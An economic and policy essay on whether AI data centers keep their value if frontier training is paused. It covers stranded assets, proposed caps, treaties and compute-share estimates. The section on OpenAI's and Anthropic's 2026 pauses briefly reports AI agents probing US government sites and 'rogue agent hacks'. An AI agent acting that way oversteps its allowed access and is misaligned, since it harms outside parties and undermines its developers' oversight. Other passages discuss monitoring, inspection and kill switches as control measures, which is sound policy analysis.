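# Whether AI Data Centers Could Be Repurposed if Frontier Training Were Restrained

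## What is the sunk-cost objection to restraining AI?

The sunk-cost objection is an argument against rules that would stop companies from training more powerful AI systems. According to this objection, companies have spent so much on AI data centers, and have promised to spend so much more, that no government would accept the cost of a pause, meaning a temporary ban on training above a set limit. Milder proposals face the objection too, including the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for in September 2026. One reply is that a ban on the largest training runs need not idle the data centers, because the same chips could still serve users, scientists and cloud customers.

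The strongest version of the objection is about what a pause could cost in the future, rather than the money already spent. Data centers earn income that a pause could cut, and lenders have claims on that income. Share prices reflect profits from models that nobody has trained yet, and spending on new sites accounts for a good part of American economic growth. Each year of building adds to what is at stake, so a government that finds a pause too expensive today will probably find it more expensive next year.

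Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centers was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. That is almost 1 percent of world output. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company forecasts and gets a firmer but narrower figure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. That total includes purchases unrelated to AI and leaves out every other company, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Epoch AI's estimate. It does show how fast spending is rising, since *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025.

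Companies have also committed to future spending. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), in *Big Tech Companies Allocate $3 Trillion to AI Spending*, put the commitments of five large firms at more than $3 trillion, some of it stretching over decades. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), an economist at Columbia Business School, projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that if developers build everything they have announced, spending would average about 2.8 percent of American GDP a year, compared with 2.4 percent for the railroads between 1865 and 1890.

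The best-known person to argue along these lines is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026. "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy," he wrote that May (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Others point to the amount of money involved. In June 2026 the Miami Herald's *Econometer*, a panel of economists and executives, considered whether public backlash could slow AI. "The capital commitments are already too large to reverse," answered Bob Rauch, one of the executives. Mark Kersey of the San Diego County Taxpayers Association thought "there's just too much money that's been invested for momentum to truly stall." Neither man was talking about a pause, and Sacks was talking about growth rather than past spending. The objection in circulation combines these claims, some of which could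 be true even if others are false.

### What the money buys

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets those numbers. Thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far the model's predictions miss, adjust the numbers slightly, share the adjustments with one another, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model, for users or inside a company. The numbers stay fixed, and each question or task is a fairly separate job. Both training and inference use compute, the processing power of AI chips. Proposed pauses usually apply to frontier training runs, which produce or substantially improve a model at least as capable as any that now exists.

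An AI data center has four main parts: chips, a network, a building and a power supply. The chips do the arithmetic, and the fast network connects them so that many can act as one machine. The building houses and cools them. New sites often need liquid cooling, because a single cabinet of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while older cabinets drew 5 to 10. The power supply includes substations, transmission lines and a grid connection that can take years to get.

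Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus, which draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the chips, network and other computing equipment $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total. At the same cost per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $41 billion, close to the $38 billion in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

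Data centers and the equipment inside them age at different speeds. Google told investors that its servers and network equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40. Roughly 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went into the equipment with the six-year life. Most of the money therefore buys things that the owner expects to replace fairly soon, with or without a pause. A long restraint would outlast the chips now in the racks, but the building and the grid connection would still be there.

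### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money already spent that no present decision can recover. Suppose a company has paid $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site. That money is gone whether the government bans frontier training or does nothing, so it cannot be a reason to prefer either choice. Economists call treating it as a reason the sunk-cost fallacy, and Kersey's remark, taken literally, comes close to this.

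Promised money is harder to classify than money already spent. A company that has agreed to buy chips in 2028 has not yet paid for them, and whether the cost is sunk depends on the contract. If the buyer can cancel for a fee, only the fee is unavoidable. If the seller can insist on full payment, the whole price is effectively sunk, although the buyer at least gets the chips. Google's $924 billion covers multiyear agreements for computing capacity and inventory, along with some leases and energy, and these probably differ a good deal in how easily Google could get out of them. People who make the sunk-cost objection tend to add promises and past spending into one total, which hides these differences.

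Only part of the objection is a fallacy, though. The money already spent is irrelevant, but the data centers it paid for still exist.

### What existing data centers can still earn

A rule that reduces the future income from a finished data center causes a real loss, whatever the site cost to build. Economists call an asset stranded when it loses value early because rules, technology or demand have changed. How much value it loses depends on what else the owner can do with it.

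The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian worked out the basic idea in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, and a second publisher would pay at most $3,500. If the first publisher walks away, the owner loses only $2,000 a day, because the press can print for the second. Klein, Crawford and Alchian used this gap to explain why firms sign long contracts or merge. Without such protection, the first publisher could wait until the press was in place and then force the price down by up to $2,000 a day. The same gap measures how much the owner would lose if the first use of the press were banned.

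Applied to a data center under restraint, and with the cost of adapting it added, this gives the stranded loss:

**stranded loss = value in present use − value in next-best use + cost of conversion**

The next-best use is the most valuable use that the rules still permit. Both values mean future earnings after running costs, counted from the day the restraint begins, so the purchase price doesn't affect the loss. If inference paid as well as frontier training and the switch cost nothing, the stranded loss would be zero, even for a site that had cost $38 billion the month before. If nobody wanted the chips for anything else, the loss would be the site's entire value in its present use. Repurposing answers this part of the objection directly, because it moves the site to its next-best use.

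A second publisher would use the printing press for the same kind of work, whereas a pause on frontier training would rule out that use of a data center for every tenant at once. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of the rival developer xAI, and part of a second site. The deal is good evidence that a large AI site is not tied to one company, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a pause, because an owner who lost a frontier developer as a customer could not simply find another with the same training plans.

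Lenders seem to have considered this problem when they financed Meta's Hyperion project, a campus of about two gigawatts that cost around $30 billion, $27 billion of it debt. Meta will rent the campus under a series of four-year leases and may leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the property goes up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta gives this guarantee in exchange for the flexibility to leave, so that the lenders still get their money back. The lenders would have had less need for it if they had been sure that someone else would pay full value for a vacated site.

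AI data centers could stay open even if their next-best use had a low value. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the standard work on irreversible investment. It shows that a firm will keep running a plant at prices far too low to have justified building it, because the construction money is already spent and only the running cost can still be avoided. On Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and about $0.9 billion a year to operate. An owner who could take in a little more than $0.9 billion a year would do better to stay open than to shut, though at that rate the site would never pay for itself. It is therefore much easier to argue that the data centers would keep running than that their investors would lose little, and the first claim does not establish the second.

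### Profits from what nobody has built yet

Much of what investors stand to lose is expected profit from data centers that have not been built and from models that would require frontier training runs. Wachter and Wachter argue that the large technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. A permitted use for today's chips cannot replace the profit from models that the law forbids anyone to train, though some planned data centers might still be worth building to run existing models.

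Yet planned spending is a poor measure of this loss. A company that cancels a $38 billion site keeps most of the $38 billion and gives up the profit it hoped to make beyond that. That profit is also in doubt. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and take in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) predicts that reluctant lenders and public hostility will force companies to postpone or cancel many announced projects even without a pause. If he is right, some of the losses blamed on a pause would have happened anyway.

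The causes of the November 2026 stock market fall, which wiped out some $3 trillion, are hard to separate. Trump and others blamed the Democratic victories in that month's elections and the regulation investors expected to follow. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks were already falling in October because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. Both explanations could be partly true.

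In the simplest example from Dixit and Pindyck's theory, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, forever. The item sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The extra $173 is the value of keeping the choice open, and it exists only because building the factory can't be reversed. The chance of a future pause would affect a data center investor much like the chance of the lower price, making waiting more attractive, so some spending would stop before any law passed. A limit announced before companies spend money on buildings and chips should strand less investment than the same limit imposed without warning afterwards.

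Sacks's argument about growth also concerns these future projects. In the first quarter of 2026 the American economy grew at a rate of 2 percent, and investment in computing equipment, software, and research and development accounted for 1.52 percentage points of that, according to Bove's reading of the official statistics. (Those categories also include much that is not AI, such as drug research.) Because this growth comes from buying and building new things, keeping old data centers busy would do little to sustain it, and repurposing is a weak reply on this point. It is less clear that growth would halt. The research firm Capital Economics expects that a retreat in AI investment could slow American growth but would be unlikely to cause a recession if demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*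 (2026). Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, thinks economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and Korea, are more likely to be hurt. That forecast is for an ordinary pullback by investors, and a legal ban might have different effects.

### The power of owners and lenders

"No government would accept the cost" can also be a prediction about politics. A pause might benefit the public far more than it costs and still fail, because the people who would lose by it are rich, organized and close to government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes technology firms seeking federal funding and regulatory support for their building plans at a time when seven of them made up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500. More people are also gaining a stake in AI investment. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the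 Bank for International Settlements, traces a shift from funding this investment out of company cash flow to funding it with debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion the largest cloud companies will need for new computing between 2025 and 2028, including about $800 billion from private credit funds.

Repurposing might reduce some of this resistance. A lender whose borrower still collects rent has less reason to fight than one facing a default. Repurposing would do less for a shareholder who invested for the profits of the next three generations of models. Not everyone with a large investment resists, though. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all have a great deal of money at stake, and they publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development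 of AI?* (2026) reports that none of the companies would risk slowing down alone, and that Trump dismissed the warnings as "negative forces."

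## Which restraints would let existing data centers keep running?

Whether an existing data center could keep running depends on the restraint. A cap on the size of training runs would rule out the largest runs but let the site keep serving users, while a full shutdown would leave its AI chips with no permitted use. Governments could also license large runs, ban certain kinds of AI research, limit which models companies may offer, or stop the construction of new sites. People call all of these a "pause", so two people who disagree about what a pause would cost may have different rules in mind.

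### Caps and licenses

Caps and licenses both need a measure of a training run's size, usually the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A cap forbids every run above a set number of FLOP, while a license allows a run above that number if officials approve it.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would use both. Developers could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counts a system as more powerful if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), if it has more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or if its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs for models above a much smaller size, perhaps one billion parameters. The rules would not cover narrow systems, such as programs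 that look for cancer in medical images.

Under a cap or a license, the owner of a finished data center could still rent out the chips for inference, but a license makes it harder to plan. An owner who might get a permit next month has a reason to hold some chips back for training, even though idle chips lose value quickly, while a ban of known length gives the owner a clear reason to convert the site. Licensing is less strict than a ban, but it could leave more hardware idle, at least until officials had a record of approving or refusing applications.

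### A treaty that keeps the chips running

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop frontier training but leave data centers open. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for arguing that using current methods to build AI far smarter than people would wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

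The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the expected size of the run, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Models that already exist when the treaty begins could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, enough to adapt them to a new task but not to rebuild them. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

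These limits are low for the industry. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the maximum compute, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum. Companies could keep running all of those models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the maximum low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

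The permitted training would use almost none of a large site's capacity. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a cluster's speed. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data center with 100,000 of them would take under three hours. Even if inspectors approved a run of the maximum size every week, training would fill less than 2 percent of the site's time, and the owner would have to rely on inference and non-AI computing for income.

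Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices, would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and bring them together. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The disruption would therefore fall mostly on universities and smaller firms, rather than on the huge campuses that the sunk-cost objection is about.

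Chip factories could also stay open if inspectors tracked each AI chip from production to installation. The treaty's governing council could limit annual output to what owners need to replace old chips and expand modestly. Without new chips, a halt lasting decades would still close the data centers, because their servers would wear out long before it ended.

A cap on training would weaken over time if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit could match today's 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run after three years. So the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications,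 such as drug discovery and climate modeling, could continue.

For a data center that rents its chips to AI developers, the research ban could matter more than the cap. Developers run many experiments that are far too small for the cap to cover, and the ban would end the ones meant to improve general-purpose models. The ban on chip research, however, might help owners. Chips lose value partly because better ones keep coming out, so today's chips would stay competitive for longer if companies had to stop designing better ones.

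Data centers could keep running only under certain conditions. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, which need to be much faster for training than for inference, or limit the speed of the chips themselves. Either could reduce a site's revenue. If inspectors could not confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to turn them off. Scher and colleagues think remote checks are not yet secure enough, so until they are, owners would probably need inspectors on site around the clock or have to leave the chips off. A shortage of inspectors could therefore force some sites to shut down temporarily, even if only training were banned.

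### The case against a full shutdown

Switching off or destroying the chips would make such a treaty safer in one respect. Otherwise, a country that decided to break out, racing to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it, could start with its existing data centers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the chips and the factories were gone, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much longer to intervene.

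They would keep the chips anyway, because existing models do useful work and a less costly treaty is more likely to be adopted. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join, since members could make and run them under inspection, while countries outside the treaty would find them very hard to buy.

Scher and colleagues' case for sparing the data centers depends mostly on inspection. They believe that governments could find the chips and check their use well enough that the extra breakout time from a shutdown is not clearly worth what would be lost. If they are wrong, the benefits of existing models would still be a reason to keep the data centers running, but probably not a strong enough one for people who think the alternative is extinction.

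### Limits on deployment

Repurposing relies mainly on inference, which a limit on deployment (making a trained model available for use) could forbid. PauseAI's proposed agency would have to approve deployments as well as training runs, and would allow them only for models without dangerous capabilities. The proposal doesn't say whether this would apply to models already in service, though that may be what matters most to a data center's owner. If it did, the site could lose much of its business on the day the rule took effect, whereas a rule limited to new models would let it keep serving the old ones.

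Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control inference too, so they want to stop training before that happens. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that using them would bring superintelligence much closer.

That judgment looks shakier now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor, and that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern. Over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. But a government that adopted the treaty today would have to decide whether to let these models keep doing AI research in the data centers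 it left running.

A narrower rule might forbid the use of AI models for AI research but allow their use in customer service, medicine and office work. Data centers would lose less business under that rule than under a general limit on deployment, but the rule would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it would be much easier for inspectors to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous.

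### Halts to construction

A ban on building new data centers would not by itself stop frontier training in existing ones, which could keep doing everything they do now. Their owners might gain, because the ban would keep out new competitors. Existing sites would not need to be repurposed, and repurposing would not help sites that were still unfinished.

A developer's losses would depend on when the ban came. A developer who had to stop after finishing the building might be able to cancel the chip order, the largest part of the cost, or install the chips elsewhere, but would be left with an expensive empty building. The ban would also need to specify whether owners of existing sites could replace their chips. If they could, the country's total computing power would keep rising even without new buildings, until the sites ran short of electricity.

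This kind of ban would affect construction workers most directly. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a project of about eight gigawatts in southern Ohio that should support 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term operating jobs. OpenAI joined the project around the time it was pausing some of its own training, so it evidently did not think a short pause in training required a pause in building.

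The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would let data center construction continue on unusual terms. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation. In it, American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause of frontier AI research. That description leaves open whether ordinary AI services would also stop at the beginning, which would affect data center owners very differently from a pause in research alone.

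In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, and every chip, old or new, would go into secure data centers that both could audit. This goes further than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would let small clusters stay outside monitored sites.

New data centers would have to be easy for a rival to disable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal collapsed, the computing power added since it began would be subject to destruction. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new sites, or the two could build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The equipment for checking compliance might add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost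 of each new site, but a lender might worry more about the kill switch. Meta's lenders wanted a guarantee in case one tenant left, and they would presumably want much more protection if a foreign government could destroy the building.

### What stopped when OpenAI paused

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused part of its development after security incidents. The pauses were short and voluntary, but they show what a company does with its chips when it restricts their main use.

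OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the earlier pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It also stopped some inference inside its research clusters, where models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and restarted these jobs one by one as it secured them. Smaller training runs continued.

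The measures applied to research, and OpenAI's account of them doesn't list any customer product as stopped. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, even though the model belongs to the family it had restricted most heavily, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes.

On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in question, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that "compute remains valuable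 and flexible" when new controls arrive.

The chips were quickly put to other work, but much of it seems to have been training and experiments on other models. A legal cap might forbid some of that work too, and the chips would then have to go to customers, scientists or others outside the research department. We can't tell from that week whether those buyers exist. The figures also cover only reinforcement learning, and they start after a disruption in July had already reduced it sharply.

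According to The Deep View, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that the company had moved a significant amount of compute and many researchers to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covered. A restraint that required this kind of monitoring would therefore create some demand for chips, although the data center would earn nothing extra from it unless the customer's bill went up.

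The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, after it had already halted the run in which the incident occurred. Tool use includes running code and searching the web. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced this pause around September 25. OpenAI said on October 23 that the work had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the restarted work as reinforcement learning and internal use of the top models, which suggests that customers had kept their access throughout.

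OpenAI published its breakdown of chip use on September 6, nearly three weeks before it announced this pause, so the breakdown can't show how the chips were used during the pause. A few weeks would also have been too short to find new tenants for a data center. Anthropic paused that summer too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were reportedly preparing at the time to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars. Neither had to give up frontier training for good, and Condon notes that OpenAI expects to pause again. An owner facing a ban of several years would have much more reason to look for other customers.

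The table compares the restraints in their simplest forms. A real law would probably combine several of them.

| Restraint | What an existing data center could still do | What it would lose | Effect on planned sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | Inference, smaller training runs, scientific and ordinary cloud computing | Frontier training | Companies could build for other uses |
| Licensing of large runs | All of the above, plus any frontier runs that officials approve | Frontier runs without a license | Depends on how often officials approve runs |
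| Ban on some AI research | Inference, research on specific applications, ordinary cloud computing | Experiments aimed at better general-purpose models | Less demand from AI developers |
| Limits on deployment | Training, ordinary cloud computing, inference with approved models | Inference with all other models | Less demand for inference |
| Halt to new construction | Everything it does now, including frontier training | Room to expand | Construction stops |
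| Full shutdown | Ordinary computing, if the owner installs other hardware | All use of the AI chips | No reason to build for AI |

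## How much computing power does frontier training use?

The final training runs of the five best-equipped American AI developers probably use 2 or 3 percent of the world's AI compute. All of their research compute, which also includes experiments and generating training data, probably comes to between 19 and 27 percent. The amount of hardware a restraint would free therefore depends mostly on whether it covers the other research as well as the final runs. Nobody outside the companies has exact numbers, and the best available estimates mix figures from 2024 and 2025.

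### Who uses the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, Epoch AI estimates. Epoch compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in AI) each can do per second, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that these speeds are theoretical and that real performance can differ.

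Some of those 20 million H100-equivalents were still in warehouses or half-installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from new hardware. If the whole industry took that long, about 16 million were running at the end of the year. If it took six months, about 12 million were.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers that cover research, training and inference together. The last column shows each estimate divided by 16 million.

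| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

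The OpenAI estimate is fairly firm because the company disclosed its data centers' power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch converted these figures into chip counts. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently been selling, then calculated how many of each type the extra power could run. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour. That gave 1.64 million, very close to the estimate based on power.

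Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which might mean it has a smaller fleet, but Anthropic also uses many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic by most accounts, already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

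The Google and Meta estimates are the least certain because we know roughly how many chips each company owns, but not how many go to its frontier lab. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guessed that DeepMind's models use about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall. It assumed that Meta's lab gets about half of the company's compute, with a range of one-third to four-fifths that it called "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy.'"

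The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million. This total leaves out some chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add a few percentage points. With the six-month delay, the five estimates would be 51 percent of 12 million, although a longer delay would also lower the Google and Meta figures, which Epoch AI calculated from chips sold. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that the five companies together probably used under half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone about 10 to 15 percent.

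### What the other chips do

So more than half of the world's AI compute was probably used for something else. At Meta, much of it ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees. These models are also large, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Google has a similar advertising business, along with search, maps, translation and self-driving cars, and it rents chips to outside customers.

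It is much less clear how computing power is used outside Google and Meta. Epoch has not attempted a full breakdown, but says likely users include smaller language model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics. Most of this work could continue under a cap on frontier training.

The five developers might not account for all frontier training. Epoch had no good estimate of the frontier projects inside Microsoft and Amazon, and none of the five is a Chinese company. A worldwide ban on frontier research would also apply to projects outside the five, so a calculation based on the five somewhat understates how much computing power it would free.

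### Research and inference inside a company

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on inference. Epoch AI estimated these figures from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, so the last months of the year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion, which brought the total for research compute to $5 billion. A longer period would make that total higher.

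Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. Most of that was probably for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would cost about $130 million at the low ends of all three ranges and about $1.2 billion at the high ends. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how uncertain the $500 million figure is.

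Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models that each company had released:

**cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

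Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for most training. At 25 percent, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit PauseAI proposed, would take about 11 million chip-hours on the Nvidia chips they assumed. It would cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and unreleased models. MiniMax may spend proportionally less on experiments because it can copy methods that already work elsewhere, but its higher share also depends heavily on one video model, and drops to about 12 percent without that model's training. Three companies are a small sample, though it would be surprising if final runs took most of the research compute at any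 large developer.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of calculation are probably different. A company prepares its final run carefully so that the chips stay busy, whereas experiments crash, wait for one another and need debugging while the company keeps paying for the chips. If final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as everything else, 9.6 percent of the spending would buy about 18 percent of the FLOP. A regulator enforcing a cap would care about the FLOP, but spending is the better guide for a data center's owner, who collects the same rent whether or not the chips are doing useful arithmetic.

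### Newer figures

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its $16.3 billion of compute spending about evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had made up more than 70 percent in 2024. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, most of it on research and training.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a fairly even split. A developer can often get answers of the same quality by training a model for longer or by using more compute for inference each time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training let it cut inference to a tenth, it would use 10 units for each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101. This reasoning applies only loosely to research compute, because most of that goes to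 experiments rather than to training the model that customers use. But it suggests that neither use will shrink to almost nothing while developers are free to choose.

Company filings from the autumn of 2026 give large totals for compute spending but don't break them down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The company reported $17 billion of revenue for the quarter and an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months and $18.8 billion over nine months, up from $4.4 billion in the same nine months of 2025. This spending is reported as a single line that covers more than the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went into research.

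Research is also getting harder to separate from inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. An agent that writes code for an experiment is running inference, even though the work is meant to help develop the next model.

### How much a ban would free

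For OpenAI, the 2024 split gives this rough calculation:

**research: 10–15% of world compute × 5/7 ≈ 7–11%**

**final runs: 7–11% × 9.6% ≈ 0.7–1%**

The table repeats the calculation for all five developers and for the even split of 2025. It also includes a version using MiniMax's 22.6 percent, in case final runs have become a larger part of research.

| Case | Share of world compute | Share spent on research | Research, as share of world | Final runs at 9.6% | Final runs at 22.6% |
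|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 split | 10–15% | 5/7 | 7–11% | 0.7–1% | 1.6–2.4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 split | 10–15% | 1/2 | 5–7.5% | 0.5–0.7% | 1.1–1.7% |
| Five developers, 2024 split | 38% | 5/7 | 27% | 2.6% | 6% |
| Five developers, 2025 split | 38% | 1/2 | 19% | 1.8% | 4% |
| Five developers, upper limit | 50% | 5/7 | 36% | 3.4% | 8% |

These estimates are precise enough to distinguish 3 percent from 30 percent, but not 2 percent from 3 percent. The first column describes chips at the end of 2025, while the 5/7 and the 9.6 percent describe spending in 2024, when OpenAI's fleet was less than a quarter as large. The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai extend into 2025, but none is available for the five large developers after 2024. Applying OpenAI's split to Google and Meta is also a guess, since both run AI features for billions of users and may spend a larger share on inference.

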